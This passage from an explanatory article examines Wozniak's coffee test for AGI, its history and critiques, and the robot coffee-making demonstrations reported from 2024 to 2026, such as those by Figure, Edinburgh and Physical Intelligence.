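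Closed cupboards are harder because no camera can see into them. The robot has to guess where this household keeps its coffee, open the door without hitting anything, look behind the things at the front, and remember what it has already searched. It can fail by giving up too soon, searching the same place twice, or taking cocoa instead of coffee. Phil's experiment hardly tested this, because every cupboard, shelf or drawer he photographed happened to contain what Claude was looking for. The simulated task of gathering tableware does require the robot to search for a mug elsewhere in the kitchen. The robot moved around unreliably and sometimes let go of the mug before reaching far enough into the cabinet.

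Choosing the right button is often harder for a robot than pressing it. Once it finds a coffee maker, the robot has to recognise the type and work out the controls from labels, symbols and the shape of the parts. If there is no label, it may have to press something and watch what happens, and it may draw the wrong conclusion. The person who tried the newer Claude models said that one told him several times to press a button on his espresso machine that was not the power button. When the machine didn't turn on, the model suggested reporting to its owner that it was broken. In simulation, the fine-tuned model sometimes tried to light the wrong burner, much as Sonnet had.

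Filters, lids and coffee grounds need careful handling. A paper filter bends when the robot grips it, and two can stick together. If one side folds over, grounds end up in the cup. A spoonful of coffee spills if the wrist tilts, and the robot has to track how much it has added. PrepareCoffee includes none of this, nor does it require the robot to add water. The nearest evidence is from lids. Nasiriany and colleagues' fine-tuned model put the lid on a simulated blender 37% of the time, which they attributed to the precision and dexterity required. They also trained a real arm, using 30 demonstrations in a real kitchen, to close the hinged lid of an electric kettle, which is easier than screwing a lid on. It succeeded in 14 of 20 trials.

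Pouring hot water is difficult because the kettle gets lighter and has to tilt further as it empties. The robot also has to watch the level in the mug through steam and stop slightly early. In the closest simulated task, tipping vegetables out of a pan, the robot generally picked up the pan but did not reliably turn it over. The robot should not rely on a second attempt at pouring, because a miss with boiling water can scald the householder. If the household uses a stove, the robot must also turn it off afterwards, which the fine-tuned model managed only 37% of the time.

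Finally, the robot has to notice when something has gone wrong. After each step, it must compare what it sees with what it should see, and know which earlier step to repeat if they differ. In a simulated toast-making task, a robot has to press the toaster's lever, wait for the toast to pop up and carry it to a plate. The fine-tuned model failed all 30 trials. It often didn't push the lever all the way down, and sometimes pushed it down and then moved at random. Making coffee involves the same kind of waiting. Checking also only helps if the robot can recognise what it is looking at. Sonnet did better when it asked to see the jar before using it, but it kept confusing a saucepan with a kettle through several photographs.

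### Are cameras enough?

People rely on touch for much of this handling, and roboticists disagree about whether robots need it too. Holson used to think that some household tasks, such as putting a key in a lock and spreading peanut butter, would require force sensing (measuring how hard the robot pushes or grips). Then the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained its robots on more demonstrations, and they did both tasks using cameras alone.

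Cameras can help a robot judge how hard it is pressing because force has visible effects. Physical Intelligence and Sunday Robotics put a camera on the robot's wrist, close to the fingers. When the robot grips something, the rubber on its fingers bends, and the object may bend too. When it spreads peanut butter, the knife dips and the bread flattens. A neural network trained on enough examples can learn to estimate the force from these changes. Holson told Scientific American that this works far better than he expected, but he still calls it an open question whether cameras are enough.

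There is a strong practical case for using cameras, because touch sensors are expensive and delicate, and engineers have spent much less time improving them. But Holson warns that a different table, lighting or sock might be enough to make a robot that relies on cameras fail. The tests in simulated kitchens don't show whether touch would help, because Nasiriany and colleagues gave their models camera images and the positions of the arm and base, but no force readings. Their robots' trouble with mugs might be due to the lack of touch, or equally to poor aim.

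Some steps in making coffee are hard to do with a camera alone. Steam can hide the water level, and the robot's own hand can hide the rim of a filter basket. Screwing the top onto a stovetop pot is probably the hardest step. A camera can show that the top has stopped turning, but the top may be either tight or cross-threaded. A person usually feels the difference at once. A robot without a sense of touch might not detect crossed threads until the pot leaks on the burner.

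## Would passing the test show general intelligence?

Passing the coffee test would not by itself show that a robot has general intelligence. A company could train a robot in thousands of homes to make coffee and nothing else, and it might then pass without being able to make toast. A pass would be much better evidence if the same robot could also do chores its builders had not prepared it for.

### How a milestone became a proof

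Critics had long complained that the Turing test focused too much on language by the time AGI researchers took up the coffee test. Cohen (2005) listed some of their complaints in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, including that the test was "not grounded in the physical world". Making coffee addresses that complaint, but the researchers who adopted the coffee test used it for several different purposes.

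Hall thought of the coffee test as a first threshold that an embodied AGI has to cross. Adams and colleagues made it one of seven milestone scenarios on a map that runs from the abilities of a newborn to those of an adult. The map ends at human-level AGI, which they labelled with Nilsson's name, so a robot that passed the coffee test would still have some way to go. They also listed 14 areas of human competence, such as memory, planning and social interaction. If a system did well on tasks covering half of these areas, in several of the seven scenarios, they thought its creators could claim "very substantial progress". At 90%, they thought the creators could say they were almost there. The same article also describes the coffee test as an equivalent of the Turing test, which fits badly with treating it as one milestone among seven.

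Goertzel had given the test an even more modest role the year before. In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) separated tests for a finished AGI from tests of partial progress. The first group included the Turing test and the "robot college student" test, in which a robot has to pass university on the same terms as a human student. The second included answering questions about a story, learning an arbitrary video game, and the coffee test, which they worded as "go into an average American house and figure out how to make coffee".

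*What is AGI?* (2013), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, offered the coffee test as a possible operational definition of AGI, meaning an observable stand-in for the concept. It quoted the same wording of the test from a 2012 article by Goertzel and others. The post ranked four such definitions by apparent difficulty: the Turing test, the coffee test, the robot college student and Nilsson's employment test. It said only that "perhaps" a robot able to make the coffee should count as generally intelligent, and its author preferred the employment test.

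By July 2022, Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* listed the coffee test alongside the student and employment tests and attributed it to Wozniak without a "perhaps". A 2024 version added that nobody had completed it yet. The entry presents these as tests for confirming human-level AGI. So in a little over ten years, a test of partial progress had come to be treated as proof of human-level AGI, although its wording had hardly changed and nobody had produced a new argument for it.

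### Nilsson's employment test

Nilsson's 2005 test is much broader than the coffee test, since it measures the share of human jobs that machines can do. He gave a sample of 22 job titles from an American employment database, including paralegal, roofer's helper, proofreader, dishwasher and marriage counsellor. He expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of these. His answer, which Hall quoted for the Foresight Institute, was that humans do all of them, so human-level AI should too.

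Hall pointed out that one job on the list, "Maid and Housekeeping Cleaner", includes the coffee test. A robot that passed would therefore have shown that it can do part of one of the 22 jobs.

The employment test also has practical problems. Nilsson required only that machines be able to do the work, not that employers replace anyone, so somebody has to decide how to measure that ability. MIRI suggested a vocational exam for each job, such as the written and driving tests for a commercial driver's licence. It admitted that this is a little unfair, since probably no single person could pass a long list of these exams. But an AGI that never slept and forgot almost nothing could presumably train for them much faster than a person.

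A developer could also cheat on a long list of tasks by writing a separate specialised program for each one and adding a simple switch that picks the right program. Adams and colleagues called this the "big switch statement", after the programming instruction that chooses between several pieces of code. Passing many tests therefore does not prove general intelligence either, if the tests are fixed in advance. Still, a collection of programs that could do most paid work would change the economy whether or not anyone called it intelligent, which is a good reason to keep Nilsson's measure. Similarly, the roboticist Rodney Brooks called what an AGI must be able to do "a murky question" and chose to discuss two specific applications instead.

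The coffee test is much cheaper to run than a set of vocational exams or a trial of two real jobs, because it needs only one robot and one willing householder. But making coffee is a small sample of what people do, so it is unclear how much passing the test would show about general intelligence.

### Hall's argument from cost

Hall, in a post for the Foresight Institute, thought one could infer a lot from a robot passing the test, for economic reasons. He reasoned that a built-in coffeemaker would cost much less than hand-coding the skills to use other people's, so anyone who builds a robot that can use strangers' coffeemakers must want it to do more than make coffee. According to Hall, the only economical way to build such a robot is to give it general learning skills, which would also let it learn "any similar domestic chore".

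Adams and colleagues kept this conclusion and added that the test would be "extremely difficult to cheat". They left out Hall's main reason for the conclusion, which was the built-in coffeemaker.

The argument works against hand-coding, but it is weaker when a company wants to be the first to pass. IBM did not build Deep Blue to meet a need for chess opponents, and a robotics company might likewise spend far more on passing a famous test than the coffee is worth. Once there is a prize for passing, we can no longer predict what the builder will do from the cheapest way to get coffee.

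Hall also compared only two methods, writing out the movements by hand and building a general learner. Learning from demonstration has since made a third method practical, in which a robot learns one chore from a very large number of examples. For example, a company could send operators to 2,000 homes and have them steer a robot through making coffee 50 times in each. At ten minutes a time, the 100,000 demonstrations would take about 16,700 hours. If an hour of operator and robot costs $60, they would cost about $1 million. These figures are invented, but the scale is plausible, since Sunday Robotics has already used more than 10,000 hours of navigation data. The resulting robot would have learned from example and practice, as Hall said it must, but making coffee would be the only chore it had learned.

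Nobody knows whether 2,000 homes would be enough. Training in thousands of simulated kitchens did not enable a robot to complete the coffee task in an unfamiliar one, which gives Hall some support. If training on a single chore keeps failing, builders may have to teach a robot many other things before it can make coffee in strange homes. Hall's conclusion would then be right, but it would rest on a discovery about how robots learn rather than on his argument from the price of a coffeemaker.

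After the coffee, the householder could find out which kind of robot has passed by asking for other chores that the builders didn't know about, first making tea, then perhaps frying an egg or feeding the cat. A robot trained only to make coffee would probably manage parts of these, since it can already open cupboards and fill things with water, but it would get worse quickly as the chores became less like making coffee. A robot that can't do a new chore at once could have a week to learn it, as in Hall's example of the 10-year-old. This would directly test Hall's claim that a robot good enough to make coffee could learn such chores.

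Adams and colleagues suggested giving the robot incomplete equipment as a subtler check. A drip coffee pot works without its lid, but a percolator does not, because boiling water shoots up through a tube and the lid keeps it in. A robot that understood this could tell which pot was still usable. They allowed that it might work this out either by simulating the physics or by generalising from pots it had seen, and either would be more than a memorised routine.

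### Why a specialised robot might get there first

Goertzel and Wigmore suggested that narrow AI easily beats tests of partial progress because general intelligence depends on many components working together. If a system needs ten components, a version with only eight may be badly impaired, and a version with six may hardly work. Building a component that cooperates with nine others is also harder than building one that works alone. So on any one task, a simple system built for it will tend to do better than an AGI that is 60% finished. They called this idea "tricky cognitive synergy" and said they had not proved it.

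If Goertzel and Wigmore are right, the first robot to pass the coffee test will probably be a specialised one, and the first pass will be the least informative about general intelligence. Later passes by robots that also cook and clean would be stronger evidence. The theory is convenient for people building an AGI, because it gives them a reason not to show impressive results along the way. Goertzel and Wigmore acknowledged this and said they would love to have a good test of their own progress.

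They also wrote that each of these tests seemed to some AGI researchers at the time to contain the heart of the problem, while others, with different theories of intelligence, thought narrow methods could probably beat the same test. The disagreement could be settled only if many people tried very hard for a long time. This makes the 2012 claim that the test was "extremely difficult to cheat" sound too confident. Goertzel was one of the twelve people who signed that claim.

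Chess is the best-known case of such a disagreement being settled. MIRI quotes Allen Newell and colleagues, who wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In 1976 the mathematician I. J. Good still thought that a program of grandmaster strength would bring us very close to machine ultra-intelligence. Deep Blue later beat Kasparov, but it could only play chess. Newell's group had warned that there might be a very effective way to play chess that was as different from human methods as the wheel is from the leg, though they saw no sign of one.

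MIRI's other example, Google's driverless car, is closer to the coffee test. MIRI suggested that an AI scientist in the 1960s might have taken a car that capable for a sign of AGI. Google built it partly by mapping almost every road in the country very precisely beforehand. A scan of the householder's flat or a database of every coffeemaker on the market would be a similar shortcut. A strict version of the test bans maps for this reason, but its rules can't exclude shortcuts that nobody has thought of yet.

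People are likely to be too impressed by a pass because a person who can make a good cup of coffee in a strange kitchen can almost certainly also make tea, follow directions and learn to use the washing machine. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* warns that giving human tests to AI can mislead, because the tests were designed to distinguish between people or to judge whether a person is fit for a task. In the discussion under his post, Goertzel gave the example of verbal analogies. Skill at them goes with many useful abilities in humans, but the programs that solved analogy problems reasonably well had no other useful abilities.

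Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher who commented on the post, proposed taking a pass seriously only if the same system had a history of learning skills, up to and including making coffee. Goertzel replied that a cheat could program the finished skill and have the system reveal it bit by bit, as though it were learning. But that would be fraud, and independent observers could expose it by choosing what the robot had to learn next. Loosemore's suggestion seems better than Goertzel allowed, and it requires only access to training records and some time with the robot.

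### Learning beforehand and working it out on the spot

The 2007 essay by Charcoal Design contains an early version of the objection that a narrow machine could pass the test. According to the blogger, Wozniak confused learning with problem-solving. People spend years learning the skills behind making coffee, but mostly they are learning to walk and find their way around. After that, they can learn to make coffee immediately if someone shows them, and can often work it out by themselves.

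A robot could get the first part without a childhood, because its makers can program the skills in. The blogger compared these skills to those of a dog, which can find its way through streets and recognise people without, in his view, creating any new knowledge. He expected engineers to build machines that could do anything a dog can, and thought they could do so without solving "the really tricky problem of genuine AI". A coffee robot might likewise combine such skills with programmed instructions for making coffee, without creating new knowledge.

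Hall would answer that no recipe covers every kitchen. The two agree that a person can cope with an unknown coffeemaker because of a general ability to work things out, but they disagree about whether a robot needs that ability to pass. That depends on what the robot finds in the kitchen. If there is a common pod machine, a well-trained robot can rely entirely on what it learned beforehand. Success would be much better evidence of intelligence if the robot found a strange Italian lever machine with no manual, because it would have to work out how to use it during the visit.

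Wozniak's emphasis on years of learning makes more sense if he meant that the skills are too hard to write down. The blogger partly concedes this when he says robots walk badly because people know how to walk but can't explain it. Roboticists now often avoid this problem by training a network on examples of the skill.

### People who cannot use their hands

Someone paralysed from the neck down would fail the coffee test but may be a brilliant physicist, so general intelligence doesn't require the ability to pass.

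Hall and the roadmap group could accept this without giving up the test. They proposed it for *embodied* AGI, and passing a test can be good evidence even if failing it means little. The group also planned for systems without working bodies. In its virtual-school scenario, an AI attends a real high-school class through a screen and doesn't need to balance, avoid obstacles or interpret video. In some scenarios, the group was willing to let a human stand in for skills such as vision and fine movement until the technology improved.

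The same idea suggests a fairer test for software, which could direct a human helper to make the coffee, as a paralysed person might. Phil's experiment with Claude was almost exactly this. The test separates knowing what to do from physically doing it, though the helper has to be careful not to solve problems for the software.

Some scientists think intelligence is so bound up with having a body that building robots is the surest route to it, according to a Queensland Brain Institute explainer on whether AI needs a body. People who have never been able to use their hands are still intelligent, which is evidence against the strongest form of this view, although they do see, hear and influence the world around them. The institute also argues that robots' bodies are already agile enough for household chores and that the real problem is making sense of the world. If so, the coffee test does measure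 a mental ability. This is at least partly right, since an operator with hand controllers can often do chores with a robot that fails at them by itself. In such cases the robot lacks the ability to control its arms, and whether that ability counts as intelligence is partly a question of definition.

### Do definitions of AGI include physical tasks?

Most of the influential recent definitions of AGI don't require physical tasks. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale on which a "competent" AGI outperforms half of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and a "superhuman" one, at the top of the scale, outperforms all of them. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, scores systems in ten cognitive areas, such as mathematics and memory, none of which requires a robot.

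OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence as a system that outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work", with no mention of bodies. Whether software alone could meet this definition depends on how much valuable work is physical, and on whether one counts jobs, hours or wages.

The forecasting site Metaculus is an exception, because its criteria for the first general AI system include assembling a complicated model car from instructions, with suitable robotic hands. The older roadmap by Adams and colleagues also included physical skill as one of its 14 areas, under the heading "actuation".

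Leaving physical tasks out of a definition of AGI makes sense for anyone who wants to measure thinking, and it avoids the problem that a paralysed physicist would fail the coffee test. But it also makes AGI easier to reach and ignores much of what people do all day. Someone who reads that AGI has arrived may reasonably expect a machine that can do the washing-up, but these definitions don't require that.

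### If desk work and coffee come apart

Software might do most desk work as well as people while no robot can make coffee in a stranger's home. Under DeepMind's definition, that software could be an AGI even without such a robot. Nilsson would give it only partial credit. Of the 22 jobs in his sample, about eight are mainly manual: housekeeper, roofer's helper, farm worker, dishwasher, home health aide, small-engine repairer, machine assembler and hand packer. Even if the software could do all the others, including security guard and tour guide, it would score 14 out of 22, or 64%. This is a rough count of job titles from one short list, and it doesn't weight jobs by how many people do them.

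The roadmap group would be more generous to a system that did well in every area except actuation. It would cover 13 of the 14 areas, or 93%, which is past the point where its creators could say they were almost there. This count probably undervalues physical skill by treating it as only a fourteenth of human competence. Even so, people would be wrong to dismiss such software because it can't make coffee. It could transform offices and laboratories first, and could presumably help with the research that robots still need.

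In the reverse case, a robot passes while software is still clearly worse than people at most desk work. The robot would meet none of the non-physical definitions and would have done only part of one job on Nilsson's list. If its builders had trained it only to make coffee, its success would be about as much evidence of general intelligence as Deep Blue's was. If it had learned to make coffee along with dozens of other chores and could learn another in a week, it would have a good claim to some general intelligence, even if it was bad at desk work. Similarly, Hall's 10-year-old would do badly as a paralegal or a financial examiner, but nobody doubts her intelligence, because she can go on to learn those jobs.

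## Which robots made coffee in 2024 to 2026, and in whose kitchens?

Four robots made coffee in widely reported demonstrations between January 2024 and November 2025, but none of their makers reported a cup made in a stranger's home. Figure's humanoid used a pod machine, and a robot arm at the University of Edinburgh used a jar of coffee and a kettle. Sunday Robotics and Physical Intelligence each taught a robot to make espresso. Both companies also tried their robots in homes the robots had not been in before, but the chores there were clearing a table and folding laundry.

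Physical Intelligence has the best figures. Its robot made a double espresso in more than 90% of attempts, but it had practised on the same machine hundreds of times, which the coffee test forbids.

### A pod machine with the cup already in place

On 7 January 2024 Brett Adcock, the founder of Figure, posted a video of the company's humanoid, Figure 01, working a Keurig pod machine. According to New Atlas, a man asks for a coffee, and the robot opens the lid, drops in a pod, closes the lid and presses the button. The man then takes the full cup out himself. The cup was in the machine from the start, and according to Sprudge, a coffee news site, somebody had also filled the water tank.

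This left the robot with four movements. It did not have to find anything or put a mug under the spout, the step where simulated robots most often failed when they tried to make coffee.

Adcock was more interested in how the robot had learned. In a post that the headset maker VIVE quoted on its blog, he wrote that "Our AI learned this after watching humans make coffee" and that the neural network takes in video and outputs trajectories, the paths the robot's hands follow. This could mean that the robot learned from film of people using their own hands, or that people taught it by teleoperation. Learning from film would be the greater achievement, because the network would have to translate human hand movements into robot ones.

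News reports gave a figure of 10 hours but disagreed about what it measured. Live Science's *This video of a robot making coffee could signal a huge step* reports that the robot learned from 10 hours of footage. New Atlas wrote that the robot took 10 hours to study video, which could refer to training time. If the footage was 10 hours long and each demonstration took a minute, the robot saw about 600 examples of a four-step task.

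Adcock's post does not give the number of attempts or the success rate, or state whether the robot had trained on the machine in the video. The room was probably Figure's own, since Adcock had announced a few hours earlier that the breakthrough happened "in our lab".

### A language model with a library of movements

Mon-Williams, Li and colleagues (2025) described the Edinburgh arm in *Embodied large language models enable robots to complete complex tasks*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2025. A person told the robot that they were tired, that friends were coming for cake, and that they wanted a hot drink and a plate decorated with a random animal. The robot chose to make coffee. It found a mug in a drawer, scooped in coffee from a jar, poured hot water from a kettle and drew on the plate with a pen. Each task took up to four minutes.

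The system, called ELLMER, combines GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, with a library of computer code that the researchers wrote. It works in this order:

1. Software turns the spoken request into text, and GPT-4 receives it with a camera image of the kitchen.
2. GPT-4 splits the request into smaller jobs, such as finding a mug, scooping the coffee and pouring the water.
3. For these jobs, the system searches the library for relevant examples. The library covers pouring, scooping, opening doors and drawers, picking things up, handing them over and drawing.
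4. GPT-4 adapts the examples to the kitchen in front of it and writes a program.
5. The robot's controller runs the program and corrects the movements as it goes, using a depth camera and a force sensor between the arm and the gripper.

This kind of lookup is called *retrieval-augmented generation*. The software turns the request and each passage of the library into lists of numbers, then picks the passages whose numbers are most similar to the request's. The library can therefore grow without GPT-4 having to process all of it for each request.

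This is close to what the Charcoal Design blogger expected in 2007. Mon-Williams and colleagues avoided part of Hall's objection to hand-coding by having GPT-4 fit general movements to the scene, but they still had to write those movements once themselves.

The force sensor lets the robot judge how much water has left the kettle without seeing it. When the arm moves slowly, the upward force needed to hold the kettle roughly equals its weight, *F* ≈ *mg*. As the water runs out, the force drops by Δ*F* ≈ Δ*m* × *g*. When 200 g of water has gone into the mug, the sensor reads about 2 newtons less, and the robot can stop pouring. At slow speeds the error was about 5.4 g per 100 g, or just under a tablespoon for a mug holding 250 g of water. The error grew when the robot tilted the kettle faster, because the water and kettle were accelerating and the force no longer matched their weight.

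The robot also used force to work a drawer and to detect when a mug had reached the table, which showed as a peak in the upward force. A bad program from GPT-4 could not do much damage, because the controller limited the gripper to 5 cm per second and 20 newtons and kept it inside a box-shaped workspace about a metre long.

The publicity for this robot made broader claims than the paper. The University of Edinburgh's *Coffee-making robot breaks new ground for AI machines* (2025) describes a robot that can make coffee "in a busy kitchen" and open drawers with mechanisms it has never encountered. The trade article *AI Meets Coffee* went further, describing an unknown environment, previously unknown objects and customers' requests. Mon-Williams and colleagues called the setting realistic but "reasonably constrained". They designed it themselves and told the system beforehand how to handle the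 kettle, the spoon and the door handle.

They also chose objects that the robot could recognise. In pilot work, the vision system sometimes confused the things people use to make hot drinks, often because they had similar shapes or were missing from its training data. It recognised the white cup used in the experiment every time, but its accuracy fell to about 90% when something hid 20% to 30% of the cup, and to about 20% when something hid 80% to 90%. In a stranger's kitchen, many cups would be partly hidden, and a robotics team would rarely get to choose them. The software took about three seconds to work out where everything was.

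The paper reports neither the number of coffee-making trials nor a success rate for the whole task. In a test with 80 requests, looking up examples raised GPT-4's score for "faithfulness", meaning that the written plan kept to the facts, from 0.74 to 0.88. The robot did not have to carry out those plans, so 0.88 is not a success rate for making coffee.

A similar project the year before needed even more instruction. *ROS-LLM* (2024) describes a robot that responds to "can you make me a coffee" by using a small open-source language model to write the sequence of actions. The model could not produce the steps from the request alone, so the researchers added a recipe-like description of them to the prompt. GPT-4 could produce the steps without that description, which fits Holson's remark that ordering them had become the easy part.

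### Two robots that pull espresso

Espresso is harder to make than pod coffee because the robot has to use a *portafilter*, a metal basket on a handle that holds the ground coffee. It has to tamp the grounds, or press them flat, then fit the rim of the basket into the machine and twist it until it locks. If the robot holds the handle at the wrong angle, the basket won't go in.

Sunday's robot, Memo, has two arms on a wheeled base. TechSpot described it making espresso in a kitchen in Mountain View, California, presumably the company's own. Memo moved up to the counter, filled the portafilter with ground coffee, tamped it, locked it into the machine, placed a cup, started the machine and delivered the espresso. Sunday's *ACT-1* (2025) lists fewer steps. The robot picks up the portafilter, tamps in mid-air, locks the basket in place and presses the button on "a standard consumer espresso machine".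 The list leaves out filling the basket, placing the cup and serving the coffee. Sunday may have included only the impressive steps, or it may have trained the robot on those first and added the others for visitors.

Sunday trained Memo on recordings of people doing chores in their own homes, rather than by teleoperation. The people wear a glove with the same shape and sensors as the robot's hand. Software then changes the recordings to look and move as though the robot had made them, because a network trained only on images of human arms would not work as well on images of the robot's arms. eWeek's *Meet Memo, the Robot That Does Real Chores* reported that Sunday had gathered data from more than 500 homes. This method avoids shipping a robot to each kitchen, and a glove costs only about $400, according to TechSpot.

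Sunday dates Memo's first espresso skill to October 2025, a month before the announcement. The company has not published the number of attempts, the success rate or the time taken for the task. It does report a "90% success rate" for converting glove recordings into robot training data, but that figure doesn't measure how often Memo succeeds at making coffee.

It is also unclear whether Memo had trained in the Mountain View kitchen or on that espresso machine. The glove data comes from many homes, so Memo might operate a new machine better than a robot that had practised on only one. Sunday could test this on somebody else's espresso machine. It did take Memo to several Airbnb homes to clear tables, and gave it a 3D map of each.

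Physical Intelligence reported its espresso-making in the same week that Sunday did, but in much more detail. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes two robot arms fixed in place beside a commercial espresso machine, with one camera pointing down between the arms and another on each wrist. A vision-language-action model, also called π∗0.6 (pronounced "pi star 0.6"), controlled the arms.

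For the measured test the robot had to make a double espresso:

- pick up the portafilter
- put it on the grinder and grind beans into it
- tamp the grounds
- lock the portafilter into the machine
- bring over a cup
- let the full shot run out
- serve it.

An attempt counted as a success only if the robot finished everything within 200 seconds and made no critical mistake, such as dropping the portafilter or spilling the coffee. Amin and colleagues put the success rate for the whole task in the "90%+ range". If the seven steps were equally hard and independent, each would have to succeed about 98.5% of the time for the whole task to succeed 90% of the time.

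The same model could make lattes and iced Americanos and wipe the machine with a towel afterwards, but the team did not measure these.

### How π∗0.6 learned from its own attempts

Physical Intelligence started by training its robots on demonstrations, as most robotics companies do, and found that this wasn't enough. A robot that only copies people will eventually make a small mistake, such as gripping a handle a centimetre too low. The scene then looks slightly different from anything in the demonstrations, so the robot's next movement is more likely to be wrong too, and the errors compound. The company wrote in *π∗0.6* (2025), its plain-language account of the work, that it is not hard to get such a robot to succeed half the time, but very hard to make it succeed every time.

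The method it developed, Recap, adds coaching and practice. In coaching, an expert watches the robot attempt the task, takes over when it goes wrong, and shows it how to recover. Ordinary demonstrations rarely include such recoveries, because a good operator seldom makes the same mistakes as the robot.

The robot attempts the task alone, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. A single mark at the end doesn't show which movement caused a failure. If the portafilter won't go into the machine, the robot may have picked it up incorrectly half a minute earlier.

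Recap deals with this by training a second, smaller network, the *value function*, to watch the camera images and predict how many steps remain until the task is done. Each step costs one point, success at the end costs nothing more, and failure costs a large penalty. So a situation 3,000 steps from success has a value of −3,000, and a hopeless one has a value far below that. The *advantage* of a movement is the points collected over the next 50 steps plus the change in value:

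A = (points over 50 steps) + V(after) − V(before)

Suppose the value is −3,000 when the robot reaches for the portafilter. If it gets a good grip, the value might be −2,900 after 50 steps. The advantage is then −50 − 2,900 + 3,000 = 50, because the robot has made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50. If it grips the handle at a bad angle, the value might fall to −3,400 over the same 50 steps, because the value function was trained on enough failed insertions to predict trouble. The advantage is then −50 − 3,400 + 3,000 = −450, so the setback is attributed to the bad grip although the robot has not yet reached the machine. These numbers are invented, and the real system rescales the values to lie between −1 and 0, but the arithmetic is the same.

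The team then retrains the main model on all the data, good and bad, labelling movements above a cut-off "Advantage: positive" and the others "Advantage: negative". Amin and colleagues generally set the cut-off so that about 40% of the robot's own data counted as positive, and they always labelled the expert's corrections positive. When the robot makes coffee, the software always gives the model the positive label, so the model produces the kind of movement that went with that label in training.

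This seems a sensible way to use failures, and other researchers have adopted it. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts Recap to GR00T for humanoids that work in shops. The simulated kitchen tests also used models from the GR00T family.

One round of this was enough for coffee. The robot had already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, which covered many tasks and many robots, and then from demonstrations of the espresso task. The team then collected 414 attempts that the robot made alone and 429 in which an expert corrected it. If each lasted the full 200 seconds, the 843 attempts took about 47 hours, not counting the time people spent resetting the scene.

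Forty-seven hours is a short time for a café that will use the machine every day, but the coffee test doesn't allow it. Recap could still help a robot prepare if Physical Intelligence ran it on hundreds of different machines in hundreds of homes. The value function might then learn to recognize bad grips in general. The company has not reported trying this with coffee.

### How good is a robot that succeeds 90% of the time?

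Amin and colleagues report how many attempts they collected for training, but not how many they used to measure the final 90% espresso success rate. With 27 successes in 30 attempts, the 95% lower bound on the robot's true success rate would be 76%. With 270 in 300, it would be about 87%. The result is impressive in either case, but the difference would matter to a café owner.

The paper and the company's plain-language account also differ on how much the practice helped. According to the paper, adding the robot's own experience cut the failure rate by about half. If that brought failures to just under 10%, the robot was already succeeding about 80% of the time. According to the company, the practice made the espresso success rate "more than double", which would mean it started below 50%. The paper's figure is probably safer. In both accounts, the number of successful espressos per hour more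 than doubled, which is possible without a doubled success rate because the robot also got faster.

Physical Intelligence also gives two different lengths for the long run it used to show reliability. It reports in the paper that the robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight, but on its web page that the robot made them from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m., which is 18 hours. These may have been different runs, or the robot may have been idle for part of the day.

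Thirteen hours is a long time for a robot to do delicate work, but the run may have included failures. A robot that took the full 200 seconds each time and never paused would make 234 attempts, of which about 23 would fail at a 10% failure rate. The company does not say how many drinks the robot made, how many attempts failed, or who supplied the beans, milk and clean cups.

Speed doesn't seem to be the obstacle to passing. Successful espresso attempts took at most 3 minutes 20 seconds, and the Edinburgh robot needed up to four minutes, while Manifold's version of the test allows 20. Either robot would have had at least 16 minutes left to come in, find the kitchen and look through the cupboards, if it had been able to do those things.

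### Getting to the machine

Physical Intelligence's arms and the Edinburgh arm worked from one spot, so they didn't have to find the kitchen. Memo can drive around, but TechSpot's account of it making espresso starts with Memo already at the counter.

*Being-0* (2025) describes a humanoid that picks up a cup in a laboratory room and then has to find the coffee machine. A vision-language model checks each camera image for the machine. If it isn't there, the software calls a skill for searching and walking towards a named object. The robot reaches a machine with a digital screen showing the available drinks and puts the cup in position. This is closer to Wozniak's picture of a robot wandering about a house, though this one started in a laboratory and its makers had given it separate skills for the parts of the job.

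A robot would also need more memory to search a stranger's kitchen than to pull a shot of espresso. In March 2026 Physical Intelligence announced a system that lets its models remember both recent and older events, and said it made tasks longer than ten minutes possible. The coffee task would be worth trying with this system and with the arms on wheels.

Robot baristas in cafés don't have to work in an unfamiliar kitchen. In June 2023, Pastis tried an iced coffee that a robot called ADAM had made in a Brooklyn coffee bar. He thought it tasted just like coffee, though he had to add the milk himself (Pastis, 2023, *An egg-shaped coffee-serving robot is competing with Brooklyn's baristas*). A café robot can serve customers because the cups, the machine and the counter stay where the owner put them, but it would be useless in a customer's own kitchen. It is a larger version of the built-in coffeemaker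 that Hall had in mind.

### What the makers claimed, and what outsiders could check

None of the four announcements claims that a robot passed the coffee test, but all make other large claims. Adcock wrote that robotics was about to have its "ChatGPT moment". The University of Edinburgh wrote that its robot could usher in the next generation of intelligent machines. Sunday presented espresso as a feat of dexterity. Physical Intelligence presented it as a test of reliability, which is a more modest claim and the one with the most evidence.

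Outsiders had little evidence about Figure 01. Live Science asked experts to explain how the robot might work, and they did so "assuming the footage shows exactly what the company claims". That condition was fair because the film was short and came with no record of earlier attempts.

TechSpot's description of Memo may be second-hand, since the site credits its picture to *Wired*, though it reads like an eyewitness report. Even a reporter in the kitchen would have seen Memo make only one espresso, or a few. The reporter could confirm that Memo made the coffee, and perhaps that nobody was controlling it, but not how often the robot fails or whether it had used that espresso machine before.

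The Edinburgh work is easier to check because it appeared in a scientific journal with a video, and the researchers put their material in a public repository. Someone with the same robot arm could try to repeat the experiment in another kitchen, which would test the system better than anything in the paper.

Physical Intelligence published recordings that run for hours, including versions at normal speed, so a viewer could count the drinks and check whether a person stepped in. This is much stronger evidence than a video of one successful cup, because it is hard to fake hours of reliability by picking the best attempt. But the company chose the setting and ran the tests, and people judged each attempt on several measures of quality, then converted those judgments into a success or a failure.

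Some roboticists still hoped to have a robot make coffee well after these demonstrations. In April 2026, Michigan Public (2026) reported that a Swiss team had made progress in getting robots to act on complex instructions. One member, Sthithpragya Gupta of the École Polytechnique Fédérale in Lausanne, had dreamed for years about what his robot might do. "I personally want the robot to make me a coffee," he said.

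### The four robots on the checklist

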